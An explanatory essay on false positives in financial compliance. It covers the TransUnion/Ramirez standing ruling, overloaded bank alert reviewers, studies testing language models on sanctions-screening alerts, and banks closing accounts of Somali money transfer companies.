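Unlike banks that stop innocent payments, credit bureaus can owe substantial damages for a false positive. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If a violation is wilful, a consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, plus punitive damages.

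Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of everyone TransUnion had sent the separate letter to between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people including him. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders.

TransUnion originally held that the Act didn't cover its alerts because Accuity stored the sanctions data in a separate database. The Third Circuit rejected this in the Cortez case, reasoning that a bureau could not escape its duties by hiring another firm to hold the information. Against Ramirez, TransUnion argued that it had done its best, that it had reasonably interpreted the law, and that putting the alerts on consumers' copies had not been technically feasible, though it did so about six months later. One of its executives agreed in court that the alerts had benefited the people they wrongly flagged.

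The jury found wilful violations on all three of the class's claims, one about accuracy and two about the letters. For each person in the class it set statutory damages of $984.22 and punitive damages of $6,353.08, which came to more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict but found the punitive damages unconstitutionally high. It cut them to four times the statutory damages, or $3,936.88 per person, which reduced the total award to about $40 million.

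At roughly $4,900 per false alert, a company would find it worth paying somebody to compare birth dates. In terms of the cost rule, the court had shifted some of the cost of a wrongful flag from the person flagged to the bureau.

### Labels that nobody can be shown to have seen

In June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of this cost by five votes to four. To sue for damages in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete harm as well as a broken law. The majority held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to lenders had standing because their injury resembled defamation. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true, but the majority answered that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist.

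The other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages over the alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to someone described in a defamatory letter that the writer left in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez had standing on the two claims about the confusing letters, because nobody had shown that any other class member had even opened the envelopes. If the 1,853 kept the same award per person, the total would fall from about $40 million to about $9 million. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

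The plaintiffs' best reply was that the count of 1,853 covered only seven months, while the law let them claim for 46. They argued that people usually ask for their credit file when they are about to borrow, so lenders had probably seen many of the other reports outside those seven months. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but found the inference too weak, and noted that the lawyers could have contacted class members and asked. This seems a fair criticism of how the lawyers ran the trial, since Ramirez was the only class member whose experience the jury heard about.

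The majority found the risk that TransUnion would pass on the remaining alerts too speculative, which is harder to accept. Justice Elena Kagan asked in dissent why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Thomas pointed out that TransUnion had already sent potential creditors false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class within seven months.

Under the ruling, a person with a hidden false label can still ask a federal court to order a correction if the risk of harm is imminent and substantial, but they have to know about the label first. To get damages, they must prove that the label reached someone else or hurt them in some other way, and the company that applied it usually has the evidence. Thomas suggested that state courts, which have their own standing rules, might hear such cases instead.

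The rule on standing applies to every damages claim in federal court, so it would also cover claims against an AI company that wrongly marks a user as dangerous. A user who loses an account at least knows something has happened and may be able to appeal. A user who has a false risk score but can't prove it had any effect would probably get no damages.

### Why the receiver of a flag obeys it

When the alert arrived, the dealer could ignore it and risk a penalty, refuse the customer and risk losing a sale, or check whether the match was real. Checking is the cheapest option only if it costs less than both the expected penalty and the expected loss from turning away an innocent customer. Suppose one alert in 5,000 is true, the penalty for selling to a listed person is $300,000, and checking takes $5 of a salesman's time. Ignoring the alert then costs $60 on average, so checking is cheaper.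 But if the customer's wife will buy the car anyway, refusing him costs almost nothing and is cheaper than checking.

The salesman may not have known that when he first refused, and comparing the birth dates would have taken him less than a minute. He may have worried more about blame than about time. A salesman who clears an alert is responsible if it turns out to be true, whereas one who refuses the sale can say he was following the credit bureau's alert.

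Two car sales are weak evidence for a general rule. In the end, Cortez was delayed by some hours and Ramirez was refused, and the trial produced no evidence of how lenders treated the other 1,852 people whose reports they received. Still, the incentives would be much the same for anyone who acts on another firm's warning, including a company that receives a flag from an AI provider's classifier. The prediction is that recipients will treat a flag as proof when checking it would take time and ignoring it could lead to a penalty.

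## The bank staff who review alerts, and language models tested in their place

Banks employ people to compare the customer with the listed person before acting on an alert, which the car salesman in the Ramirez case declined to do. These reviewers are supposed to release innocent customers' money and catch the rare alert that is true. Official records describe reviewers clearing customers who really were on a sanctions list, in one case six times. Researchers have recently tested language models on parts of the job. The models raised far fewer false alarms than simple rules did, but in the test closest to real review work they also cleared about 2% of the listed people they reviewed.

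### Two levels of review

Banks usually divide the work between two levels. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* describes a level-1 analyst who closes an alert if the birth date or name clearly rules the customer out, and otherwise sends it to a level-2 investigator, who has more time and can ask the customer for documents. Under the study's policy, a different nationality is not enough to close an alert, since people can hold several.

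Names alone can be very poor evidence of identity. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 755,540 pairs of records drawn mostly from sanctions lists and registers of politicians, gives the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of banned persons. They also share a country, and only their fathers' names, home towns and national ID numbers show that they are different people. A rule-based matching program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

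A level-1 analyst can only use details that the bank has recorded. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms since February 2022. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that some customer records had no birth date or only a placeholder. The analyst then can't apply the date test, so an alert that should take a minute has to go to level 2.

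### How many analysts a queue needs

The number of level-1 analysts a bank needs follows from simple arithmetic:

**analysts = alerts per day × minutes per alert / working minutes per analyst per day**

Suppose a bank gets 2,000 alerts a day, each takes 10 minutes to review, and an analyst has 400 minutes a day for reviewing. Each analyst can close 40 alerts a day, so the bank needs 50 analysts. If it employs only 40, the backlog grows by 400 alerts a day unless they cut their time per alert to eight minutes. Even 50 analysts have no spare time, so if alerts double for one day, perhaps because a government adds names to its list, the team is left with a backlog of 2,000 that it never clears.

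If one alert in 5,000 is a true match, as at the invented bank in the first section, the team sees a true match every two and a half working days. Each analyst sees one about every 125 working days, or roughly twice a year. An analyst who closed every alert unread would therefore make only about two mistakes a year, and would look very productive.

Halving the false alerts would let the same 50 analysts spend 20 minutes on each alert. But each analyst would not see true matches any more often unless the bank also cut the team. With 25 analysts, each would see a true match about every three months.

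Many real firms see far fewer true matches. Among firms that told the FCA about their automated and repeat screening, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. Many of these firms are presumably small, and some listed people may have got past them. True matches do exist, because the value of assets that firms reported as frozen in the UK rose to £37 billion in 2024–25. They seem to be concentrated in a few firms, and staff at most of the others may never see one.

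The main effect innocent customers notice is delay. About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolved alerts on customers' names within one working day on average, and 47% said the same of payment alerts. More than a quarter took three to five days to resolve name alerts, and about a fifth took that long with payment alerts.

### HSBC's four reviewers

The worst of the documented queues was at HSBC's American bank. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate, an internal review in March 2008 found four employees handling 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month about suspicious wire transfers. At 14,000 alerts over 21 working days, each employee had about 167 alerts a day, or less than three minutes per alert in an eight-hour day without a break.

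These were money-laundering alerts, which HSBC's software raised because of the size of a transfer and the type and location of the customer. To close one properly, a reviewer has to work out whether the transfer makes sense for that customer's business. That usually takes more than three minutes, though three minutes might be enough to compare two birth dates.

In 2007, senior executives had told the department to freeze its staffing as part of a drive to cut costs and raise the bank's return on equity. By the 2012 settlement, HSBC had about 430 people reviewing these alerts, more than a hundred times as many as in 2008.

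FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, reported in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012) that thousands of alerts piled up in the meantime and that staff often cleared alerts without adequate review. In 2008 the bank cleared more than 4,000 at once by lowering one country's risk rating from "cautionary" to "medium", which meant nobody had to review them.

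Many of the neglected alerts were worth reading. HSBC later reviewed thousands of backlogged or cleared alerts and filed hundreds of suspicious activity reports, covering billions of dollars in transactions made more than a year earlier. A report is only a suspicion, but hundreds of reports from thousands of alerts suggest a precision of at least a few per cent, far higher than in sanctions screening. HSBC is therefore good evidence of what happens when a bank employs too few reviewers, but weaker evidence that false alarms make reviewers careless, since these reviewers would have struggled even with accurate alerts.

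Hiring more people did not solve the problem by itself. HSBC used reviewers in India to help clear its backlog of alerts, according to The Hindu's report on a US Senate inquiry. After bank regulators assessed the work, HSBC had to re-review more than a third of the alerts that these and other reviewers had resolved.

Pressure to keep up can cause similar harm even without a backlog. In one of the FCA's recent cases, analysts at a wholesale bank skipped compulsory sanctions checks because they were under pressure to meet internal targets. As a result, the bank processed salary payments linked to work on ships whose owner was under sanctions.

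### The customer whom PayPal cleared six times

PayPal's reviewers saw a correct sanctions match and still cleared it. OFAC's 2015 *Settlement Agreement* with the company covers several sanctions programmes, but its most serious part concerns one customer, Kursad Zafer Cire. The US government listed him in January 2009 under an order against people who help to spread weapons of mass destruction. PayPal's filter was not working properly and missed him for about six months.

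When the filter did flag him, a reviewer thought the alert only required confirming his name and address, and closed it without requesting anything. The filter flagged him four more times between September and November 2009. Each time, a different reviewer closed the alert as an apparent duplicate because colleagues had closed the earlier ones.

In February 2013 a sixth reviewer did follow the procedure, restricting the account and asking for documents. Cire sent a copy of his passport, which showed the same date and place of birth as the list. The reviewer cleared him anyway, apparently after misunderstanding why the filter had flagged him. PayPal blocked the account that April, after a seventh alert.

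By then PayPal had processed 136 transactions for Cire, worth $7,091.77. The first took place on 20 October 2009, after reviewers had closed at least two alerts, so a correct decision on either of those would have prevented all 136. PayPal paid about $7.7 million to settle the whole case, which covered 486 transactions worth roughly $44,000.

Nobody had compared the birth dates, so each new dismissal made the file look safer without adding any evidence. The four reviewers who followed their colleagues still had some reason to do so. If an earlier reviewer has compared the dates and found a conflict, reviewing the same alert again wastes time, which is why banks keep whitelists of cleared customers.

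The Bank of Scotland's reviewer got further and made a different mistake. The bank's sanctions filter had missed the customer because of how his name was spelled in his passport. But the bank also checked customers against a commercial list of politically exposed persons, people whose public positions make them a higher corruption risk, and that list contained the passport spelling. According to OFSI's penalty notice, this check raised an alert the day after he opened the account, and the bank began reviewing it 13 days later.

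The reviewer searched for news about the customer and found that he had been sanctioned, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed him from their lists, when only the EU had. Over the next four days, the account received £75,000 of the £76,000 it took in overall. The bank restricted the account only after an investigation of a related one.

The bank had not explicitly told these reviewers to pass every possible sanctions link to a sanctions team. Such an instruction would probably have caught the error, because it would have applied regardless of what the reviewer believed about the lists. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), which draws lessons from the case, advises firms to make sure staff know when to escalate a concern, whom to contact and how.

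### Experiments on rare targets

Regulators publish failures, so these cases can't show what share of true matches reviewers miss. In a related laboratory study in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the target objects when those objects were rare than when they were common.

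Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later let searchers correct their previous answer, and the searchers caught many of their own misses. That suggests some of the errors came from pressing the "nothing there" button too quickly out of habit rather than from failing to see the object. Wolfe's group responded by testing harder images, and searchers still missed many rare objects even when they could correct themselves.

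We are only inferring that the same thing happens to compliance analysts. Analysts compare two records side by side using a list of things to check, whereas searchers have to find an object hidden in a picture. PayPal's sixth reviewer didn't miss a hidden item, because the passport with the matching birth date was already in the file. The habit of answering "no" may well carry over to analysts, and the four copied dismissals look a lot like it. A proper test would put known true matches into a real queue at different rates and count how many the analysts caught.

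### The Federal Reserve's name-matching test

A language model doesn't get bored, and it can interpret a name in a way that a spelling score can't. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), who work at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested whether this helps. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four others: an identical one, an unrelated one, the same name or address written differently, and a similar-looking one that belonged to someone else. Each model scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

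Addresses show why spelling scores do badly here. "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14" and "Via L. Rocci, No. 14" are the same place, while "Via Lorenzo Ricci 12" is somewhere else. Plain edit distance rates the wrong address 90% similar to the first and the right one only 45%. No threshold can accept the right address and reject the wrong one, because the wrong one scores higher. A model that can match "L." to "Lorenzo" is much more likely to tell them apart correctly.

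Across match thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced on average 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. Four smaller models from the same companies cut false positives by 80% and also found 11% more of the true matches. The researchers gave the fuzzy method some help by first expanding common abbreviations such as "ltd" and "rd".

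A 92% cut would leave the invented bank with about 160 of its 2,000 daily alerts, which four analysts could handle instead of 50. About one alert in 400 would then be true, up from one in 5,000, though an analyst would still close almost all of them.

A real bank probably shouldn't expect quite so much. Half of the pairs in the test were true matches, and another language model, GPT-4o, helped write the difficult ones, which Allen and Hatfield then checked by hand. The names and addresses came from ten countries, all in Western Europe, North America or Australasia. The researchers left out people's names because OFAC's lists contain so many transliterations of them. The test therefore skipped one of the hardest parts of the job, which the Bank of Scotland's filter had failed on.

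The larger models were also roughly 25,000 times slower than the fuzzy methods. They took about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. A larger model would need 75 minutes to compare one name with 10,000 listed names in turn. In the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment, it could make about 22 comparisons, unless the bank ran many at once.

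The researchers' solution was a cascade that uses simple methods for the easy cases and the language model only for the rest. The program first checks whether the two texts are identical, and if so scores them 100. If not, it calculates a fuzzy score. It treats pairs scoring below 45 as different and those above 98 as the same, and sends the rest to the language model. This cut the running time by 45% with practically no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest model halved the remaining time.

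They chose the limits of 45 and 98 by checking how well fuzzy scores matched the right answers in their own data, so another bank would have to find its own limits. The lower limit matters most for safety, because a listed company that scores 44 under an unfamiliar spelling is cleared without being passed to the model, which might have recognised it.

### The November 2026 test

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* tests something closer to a level-1 analyst's work. Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, used the UK and EU sanctions lists to build 12,200 synthetic customers. 1,200 were listed people, often with a respelt name or a small error in the birth date, and the other 11,000 were innocent. A fuzzy name filter raised alerts, and three language models that a bank could run on its own computers reviewed them under a written policy.

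Huyut compared the models with a simple date rule. The rule closes an alert if the customer's birth date conflicts with every date on the list entry, and sends all other alerts to level 2. Small slips, such as a swapped day and month, don't count as conflicts. Before running the test, he registered a safety criterion. A model would pass if its miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the date rule's, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

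| Reviewer | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed, first analysis | Listed people missed out of 1,097, corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 17 |

In the first analysis all three models passed, and Gemma looked better than the date rule on both counts. But the rule shouldn't have missed any listed person, because Huyut had not meant to give any of them a conflicting birth date. He traced the misses to a bug in the program that generated the customers.

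The program was supposed to create small slips by changing one digit of the day. When that produced an impossible or very late day, such as the 0th or the 38th, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 31st could turn into a customer born on the 18th, which is a real conflict under the policy. This happened to 21 customers. The rule correctly closed their alerts, but the analysis counted each closure as missing a listed person. It also credited models that wrongly kept these alerts open with catching a listed person.

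Without those customers, the date rule missed nobody and the models missed between 17 and 24 people each. Every model's uncertainty range now extended beyond two points, so none met the safety criterion. Huyut reported both analyses and, to his credit, made the error public. He had registered the criterion in advance and included a rule simple enough that any miss had to mean something was wrong.

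The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek mostly treated small errors in dates as conflicts, contrary to the policy it was given. Gemma more often treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different name. Qwen usually described both the name and the date correctly but closed the alert anyway, so a supervisor who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong. A bank could catch Qwen's kind of error automatically by checking whether the decision follows from the model's assessment.

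Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off on real records. Their rule-based program missed only 0.6% of true matches, but its reported results imply that it also matched about 60% of the pairs that were really different people or companies. An open model with tuned instructions cut that to about 5% but missed 2.1% of the true matches. (These pairs all looked alike to begin with, so the error rates are much higher than a bank would see across all its customers.)

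The date rule may be even harder to beat in practice than it was in Huyut's test. The models saved work mostly on invented customers who had the same birth date as a listed person and a similar surname. Few innocent customers of a real bank share a listed person's exact birth date, so the rule would clear most false alerts on customers by itself, provided the bank and the list both have the date. A model would be more useful where the date is missing, as it usually is for payments. Huyut used only listed people with recorded birth dates, so he couldn't test this.

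He suggests letting the rule decide about dates and the model only about names, with people checking a sample of the alerts that the model closes. That seems sensible, but he hasn't tested it. Neither he nor the Federal Reserve researchers measured human analysts on the same cases, so we don't know how a model that misses 2% compares with a given bank's staff. It may do worse than a careful analyst but much better than a tired one.

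### Names that never reach the queue

In Huyut's test, the fuzzy filter that runs before any review missed several times as many listed people as any of the models did, raising no alert for 83 of the 1,200. It found every exact name, but only 69% of Arabic-origin names in their Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a second method, which turns names into lists of numbers and can compare them across alphabets, raised this to 74% but also increased the total number of alerts by about a quarter.

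The FCA found gaps like this in British firms' filters. Some left out one-word names by default, and others failed to raise an alert when a name was too long for the system. In some, an honorific lowered the match score below the threshold. A bank can't catch the people its filter misses by improving its reviewers, because those people never appear in the review queue.

### Human intervention under EU law

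From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will limit how far banks can automate decisions about customers. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* explains that banks may use AI in checking customers only if there is "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to take on, refuse or keep a customer, or to check one more or less closely. The customer will also be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

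It is unclear whether closing a level-1 alert counts as one of these decisions. If it does, a bank can't simply let a model close alerts on its own, which is where most of the savings would come from. If it doesn't, the rule mainly protects customers whom the bank refuses or investigates, who have a reason to ask for an explanation. A listed person whom the model wrongly clears will never complain. Huyut argues that human checks should therefore concentrate on the alerts the model closes.

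Human involvement alone does not make review meaningful. Six people intervened in Cire's case, and a record of their decisions would have shown a person behind each one. To test whether review is meaningful, a regulator could ask the bank to add some known true matches to the queue and report how many the reviewers stop.

AI companies also have people review some of what their classifiers flag. The prediction is that reviewers who see mostly false alerts will come to clear them routinely unless the company sends them fewer, better alerts. Extra staff would help with a backlog like HSBC's, but would do little to stop a reviewer who has closed thousands of false alerts in a row from expecting the next one to be false too.

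## Bank account closures for Somali money transfer companies

A company that sends migrants' money to Somalia needs a bank account to pool the cash its agents collect and to pay its partners abroad. Between 2013 and 2015, Barclays in Britain and Merchants Bank of California decided to close such accounts, after most other banks had stopped serving these companies. Migrants seem to have kept sending money, but more of it travelled as cash, which the authorities find harder to trace.

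GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, cites an Oxfam estimate that Somalis abroad sent home $1.3 billion in 2015, about as much as Somalia received in official aid. Around $215 million of that came from the United States, or roughly $2,600 for each of the 82,000 Somalis living there.

### Barclays and Dahabshiil

In May 2013, after an internal review, Barclays gave notice that it would close the account of Dahabshiil, one of the largest companies sending money to Somalia. About 100,000 Somalis in the UK used Dahabshiil, according to International Business Times' *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to Keep Money Flowing to Somalia*. Center for Global Development's *And Then There Were None?* (2015) reports that Barclays dropped nearly 90% of its UK money transfer customers in 2013, and that HSBC had left the business in 2012,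 after a US penalty of almost $2 billion.

Dahabshiil sued under competition law, claiming that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. It presented evidence that Barclays had around 70% of the market for banking money transfer companies, and Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *United Kingdom interim injunctions in competition litigation* (2013) notes that Barclays chose not to contest the figure at that stage. On 5 November 2013 the High Court ordered the bank to keep the account open until a trial. Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case* explains that Dahabshiil had found no comparable bank, while Barclays was unlikely to lose money by waiting.

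Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) records that the judge who made the order left both the alleged abuse and the bank's justification for trial. The two sides settled in 2014, so no court ever decided whether Barclays had broken the law. Dahabshiil kept its account only until late that year.

Competition law is an odd protection here because it helps only against a bank with market power. Barclays looked dominant partly because its competitors had already left, and those banks had faced less risk of a competition claim when they did. If anything, this gives a bank a reason not to be the last one serving an unpopular group.

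### Merchants Bank of California

Merchants, the American bank in the same position, had one office and $93 million in assets, yet it handled about two-thirds of the money sent from the US to Somalia, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Carson Lender Had Big Role in Somalia Money*. That would be over $140 million a year, more than its total assets. Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and others had already dropped the business.

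In spring 2014 Merchants told several of these companies that it would close their accounts on 20 June, citing changing regulatory requirements and expenses. It then extended the deadline to the end of July, and later told about ten Somali companies that they could keep their accounts, as American Banker's *Calif. Bank Reverses Course on Somali Money Transfers* reported. But in June its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had placed it under a consent order, a binding agreement to fix its controls. Early in 2015 Merchants wrote that it could not "in good faith" meet the order's terms, according to IPS's *U.S. Cuts Off Economic Lifeline to Somalia* (2015), and it closed the accounts on 6 February.

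Some companies could not find another bank. In GBH's *Terrorism Fears Complicate Money Transfers for Somali Americans* (2015), a regional manager for one of them, Amal USA, said his business outside Atlanta had basically closed.

Merchants really was failing to check its customers, and FinCEN (2017) later fined it $7 million for wilful violations of anti-money-laundering law. Bank insiders owned or managed some of the money transfer and cheque-cashing businesses that Merchants served, and they pressed staff to process those businesses' transactions without question. FinCEN's announcement did not accuse the Somali companies of anything, but they lost their accounts at Merchants and no better-run bank would take them.

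### Why dropping everyone can be cheapest

A bank with a group of risky customers can keep them all without checking them, check each one and keep the good ones, or drop them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has ten money transfer companies as customers, and each earns it $25,000 a year after ordinary running costs. One of the ten will cause a violation that costs the bank $5 million. Checking a company properly costs $40,000 a year, mostly in staff time, however small the company is.

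| What the bank does | Yearly result if a check costs $40,000 | Yearly result if a check costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all ten unchecked | −$4.75 million | −$4.75 million |
| Checks all ten and always finds the bad one | −$175,000 | +$75,000 |
| Checks all ten but misses the bad one 10% of the time | about −$670,000 | about −$420,000 |
| Drops all ten | $0 | $0 |

At $40,000 a check, the bank should drop everyone, though nine of the ten are sound and it could identify them perfectly. With perfect checks, the rule is:

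**check each customer only if (share of good customers × income per customer) > cost of checking one customer**

Here the left side is 0.9 × $25,000, or $22,500. The fine doesn't appear in the rule. It stops the bank from keeping every customer unchecked, but once the bank has ruled that out, a fine ten times as large would make no difference. The fine matters again when checks are imperfect, because even a 10% chance of missing the bad customer adds about $500,000 to the expected cost. In that case cheaper checks aren't enough, and the bank also has to believe that it won't pay the full penalty for an honest miss.

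None of these sums includes the losses of the nine sound companies or the families who depend on them.

Some banks charged money transfer companies more. The companies told GAO that banks charged them monthly compliance fees of between $100 and several thousand dollars, and that some bank charges had doubled or tripled. Fees can cover the cost of staff, but the risk of a penalty is much harder to price. A bank can't see the thousands of people who use a transfer company, and several banks told GAO that they didn't know how much checking regulators would consider enough. Merchants' penalty was $7 million, which is more than any plausible account fee would have covered and almost 9% of the $81 million in assets that American Banker's *Calif. Bank's Decision Imperils U.S.-Somalia Money Pipeline* gave for the bank in 2015.

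### The banks' case and the regulators' reply

Barclays defended its decision by saying that it did not want to help launder money or finance terrorism unwittingly, and that it could be fined if it did, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. The worry had some basis, since US Treasury officials told GAO that some Somali companies had in the past moved money to assist the armed group al-Shabaab.

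The law also largely favored the banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires a bank to end a relationship whose risk it can't manage. The Treasury says it can't order banks to open or keep accounts.

Regulators replied that banks should judge customers one at a time. In October 2014 the FATF warned against "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". FinCEN issued a similar warning that November. When it fined Merchants in 2017, its acting director repeated that banks could manage the risks of money transfer companies as they did those of other customers.

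Banks and transfer companies asked for something firmer than guidance, such as a promise not to take enforcement action against banks that completed specified checks. US agencies refused because they thought immunity would weaken the fight against money laundering. That was a reasonable concern, but the refusal left banks with the risk that had led them to close the accounts. Guidance alone had already worked badly. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that, anecdotally, some transfer companies lost their accounts after regulators issued joint guidance in 2005, the opposite of what the regulators intended.

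### Fourteen reasons to do more than the law requires

The arithmetic assumes that a bank knows its costs and weighs them. But *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) points out that banks often cite the cost of checking but rarely disclose a calculation for a particular customer, if they make one. The chapter draws on a 2011 South African study of why banks insisted on full identity checks for basic accounts when the law allowed simpler ones. Compliance officers interviewed for the study gave 14 reasons, which fall into five groups.

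| Group | Reasons for over-compliance |
|---|---|
| The law | Unclear rules |
| Standards without legal force | Expecting stricter rules later, and not wanting to rebuild systems twice |
| Business considerations | A cautious industry; other risks, such as fraud; computer systems that are costly to change |
| The bank itself | A culture of following the spirit of the law; one strict procedure for everybody; lack of expertise; demands from foreign parent or partner banks; copying foreign banks; reluctance to let front-line staff use discretion; fear of penalties for the bank and its managers |
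| Supervisors | Believing that the supervisor won't tolerate errors; wanting to stay on good terms |

None of the 14 is a fact about a particular customer, so a customer can't do much to change them by behaving well. Several would also persist even if checking became cheap. For example, a bank that doesn't trust its front-line staff's judgement will apply one rigid rule however good its information is.

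The study covered one country and a different decision from closing accounts, and it didn't measure how much each reason mattered. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same pressures contributed to the closures, and the timing is consistent with this. HSBC settled in December 2012, five months before Barclays gave notice to Dahabshiil. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was penalised $8.9 billion for violating US sanctions, and four months later the FATF called for case-by-case judgement. De Koker and Casanovas think the fines influenced banks more than the FATF's call did. They add that supervisors seldom examined why a bank had refused a customer, so banks learned that nobody much minded such refusals.

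### Did the money stop?

The closures are easier to document than the harm they caused. GAO interviewed 12 money transfer companies serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, and nine had turned to cash couriers or armoured trucks. The four companies specialising in Somalia were affected most. Two had no company bank account left, and all four were moving money outside the banking system.

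One company serving Haiti said its monthly cost of moving money from its agents to its main account had risen from about $15,000 to $90,000. But most of the companies said they had raised their prices slightly or not at all, and had cut profits or other costs instead. GAO also spoke to six small groups of people who sent money home. They were generally satisfied, though some Somalis disliked having to pay in cash. Companies that had closed for good were presumably hard to include, so the interviews may make the outcome look better than it was.

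Treasury officials told GAO that they saw no evidence of falling remittances. They cited World Bank estimates that transfers from the US were still growing, but the World Bank publishes no estimate for Somalia. US data couldn't show whether remittances had fallen either, because banks' reports on remittances leave out the transfers they make for money transfer companies, and the customs form for cash leaving the country doesn't identify remittances.

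Even the $215 million figure doesn't show whether Merchants' exit had an effect. Non-profit groups were already using it in 2014, before the bank left, and GAO gives the same number for 2015, which looks more like one estimate used twice than a sign that nothing changed.

The evidence on prices is also weak. The Center for Global Development found that sending money from the UK to Somalia began to cost more after Barclays' decision, but called this "merely suggestive". Dahabshiil still had its account for much of that time, so lost banking access can't be the whole explanation.

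The best-supported effect of the closures is a shift to cash, which also weakens the case for them. A bank that drops a transfer company reduces its own risk, but the money may then cross borders as cash, with no bank checking for suspicious payments. In 2018, GAO recommended that the Treasury find out how extensive this shift was.

### Correspondent banks and lost exports

Researchers have better data on a related kind of closure, the ending of correspondent banking relationships. A correspondent bank holds deposits for a bank in another country and makes international payments for it. Many large banks ended such relationships after the BNP Paribas penalty. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, asked 91 banks in eastern Europe, Central Asia, North Africa and nearby countries why their correspondents had withdrawn. The most common answer, given by 37%, was that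 the business didn't justify the cost of the extra checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement, and only 3% said their own customers wanted the service less.

The study then followed exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. It compared firms in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent bank with similar firms in towns where none had yet. Affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35 percentage points less likely four years later. After two years their exports were 53% lower. They made up part of the loss by selling more at home, but after four years they employed about 12% fewer people than the comparison firms.

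Those effects are surprisingly large, given that one lost relationship at one local branch could put a town in the affected group, although on average about 60% of an affected town's branches had lost one. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), by two of the researchers, describes a 2024 analysis that linked each firm to its own main bank. After four years, the chance of exporting had fallen by about 20 percentage points instead of 35, and exports were 57% lower. The exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which seems solid and remains the same in the latest version, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, which the *Review of Financial Studies* has accepted.

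The result probably doesn't carry over to Somali families. An exporter may need a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the goods have shipped, and a cash courier can't provide one. A courier can still take money to a relative, although this is a poor substitute for a bank transfer.

### Longer notice and a duty to explain

Each remedy would affect the bank's decision differently. Shared customer checks, which de Koker and Casanovas favour, would lower the cost of checking. Protection for honest mistakes would lower the expected penalty. A legal right to payment services would prevent banks from dropping all such customers, though somebody would still have to pay for the checks.

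Governments have mostly chosen milder measures. The US Treasury's De-Risking Strategy of April 2023 called profitability the main factor in banks' decisions. It recommended more consistent supervision and looked for ways to lengthen the notice that banks give charities and money transfer companies, but it did not adopt a right to an account. Under another proposal, a US agency abroad would receive emergency humanitarian funds and pass them on. Treasury staff told GAO that making such transfers easier could reduce a badly governed country's motivation to reform.

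In August 2025 a US executive order directed bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and called for banking decisions to be based on individual, objective analysis of risk. The order was aimed mainly at banks that drop customers over their politics, religion or lawful line of business. It may weaken one motive for over-compliance, but a bank can still close a transfer company's account on the grounds that the checks cost too much.

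Under new British rules, a payment provider closing an account must generally give 90 days' notice instead of two months and explain its decision specifically, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. The rules cover only contracts made from 28 April 2026, so they can't have had much effect yet. Merchants' Somali customers had at most a few weeks in 2015, so 90 days would have been an improvement. But longer notice helps only if another bank will take the customer, and Dahabshiil couldn't find a comparable bank in the six months before its injunction.

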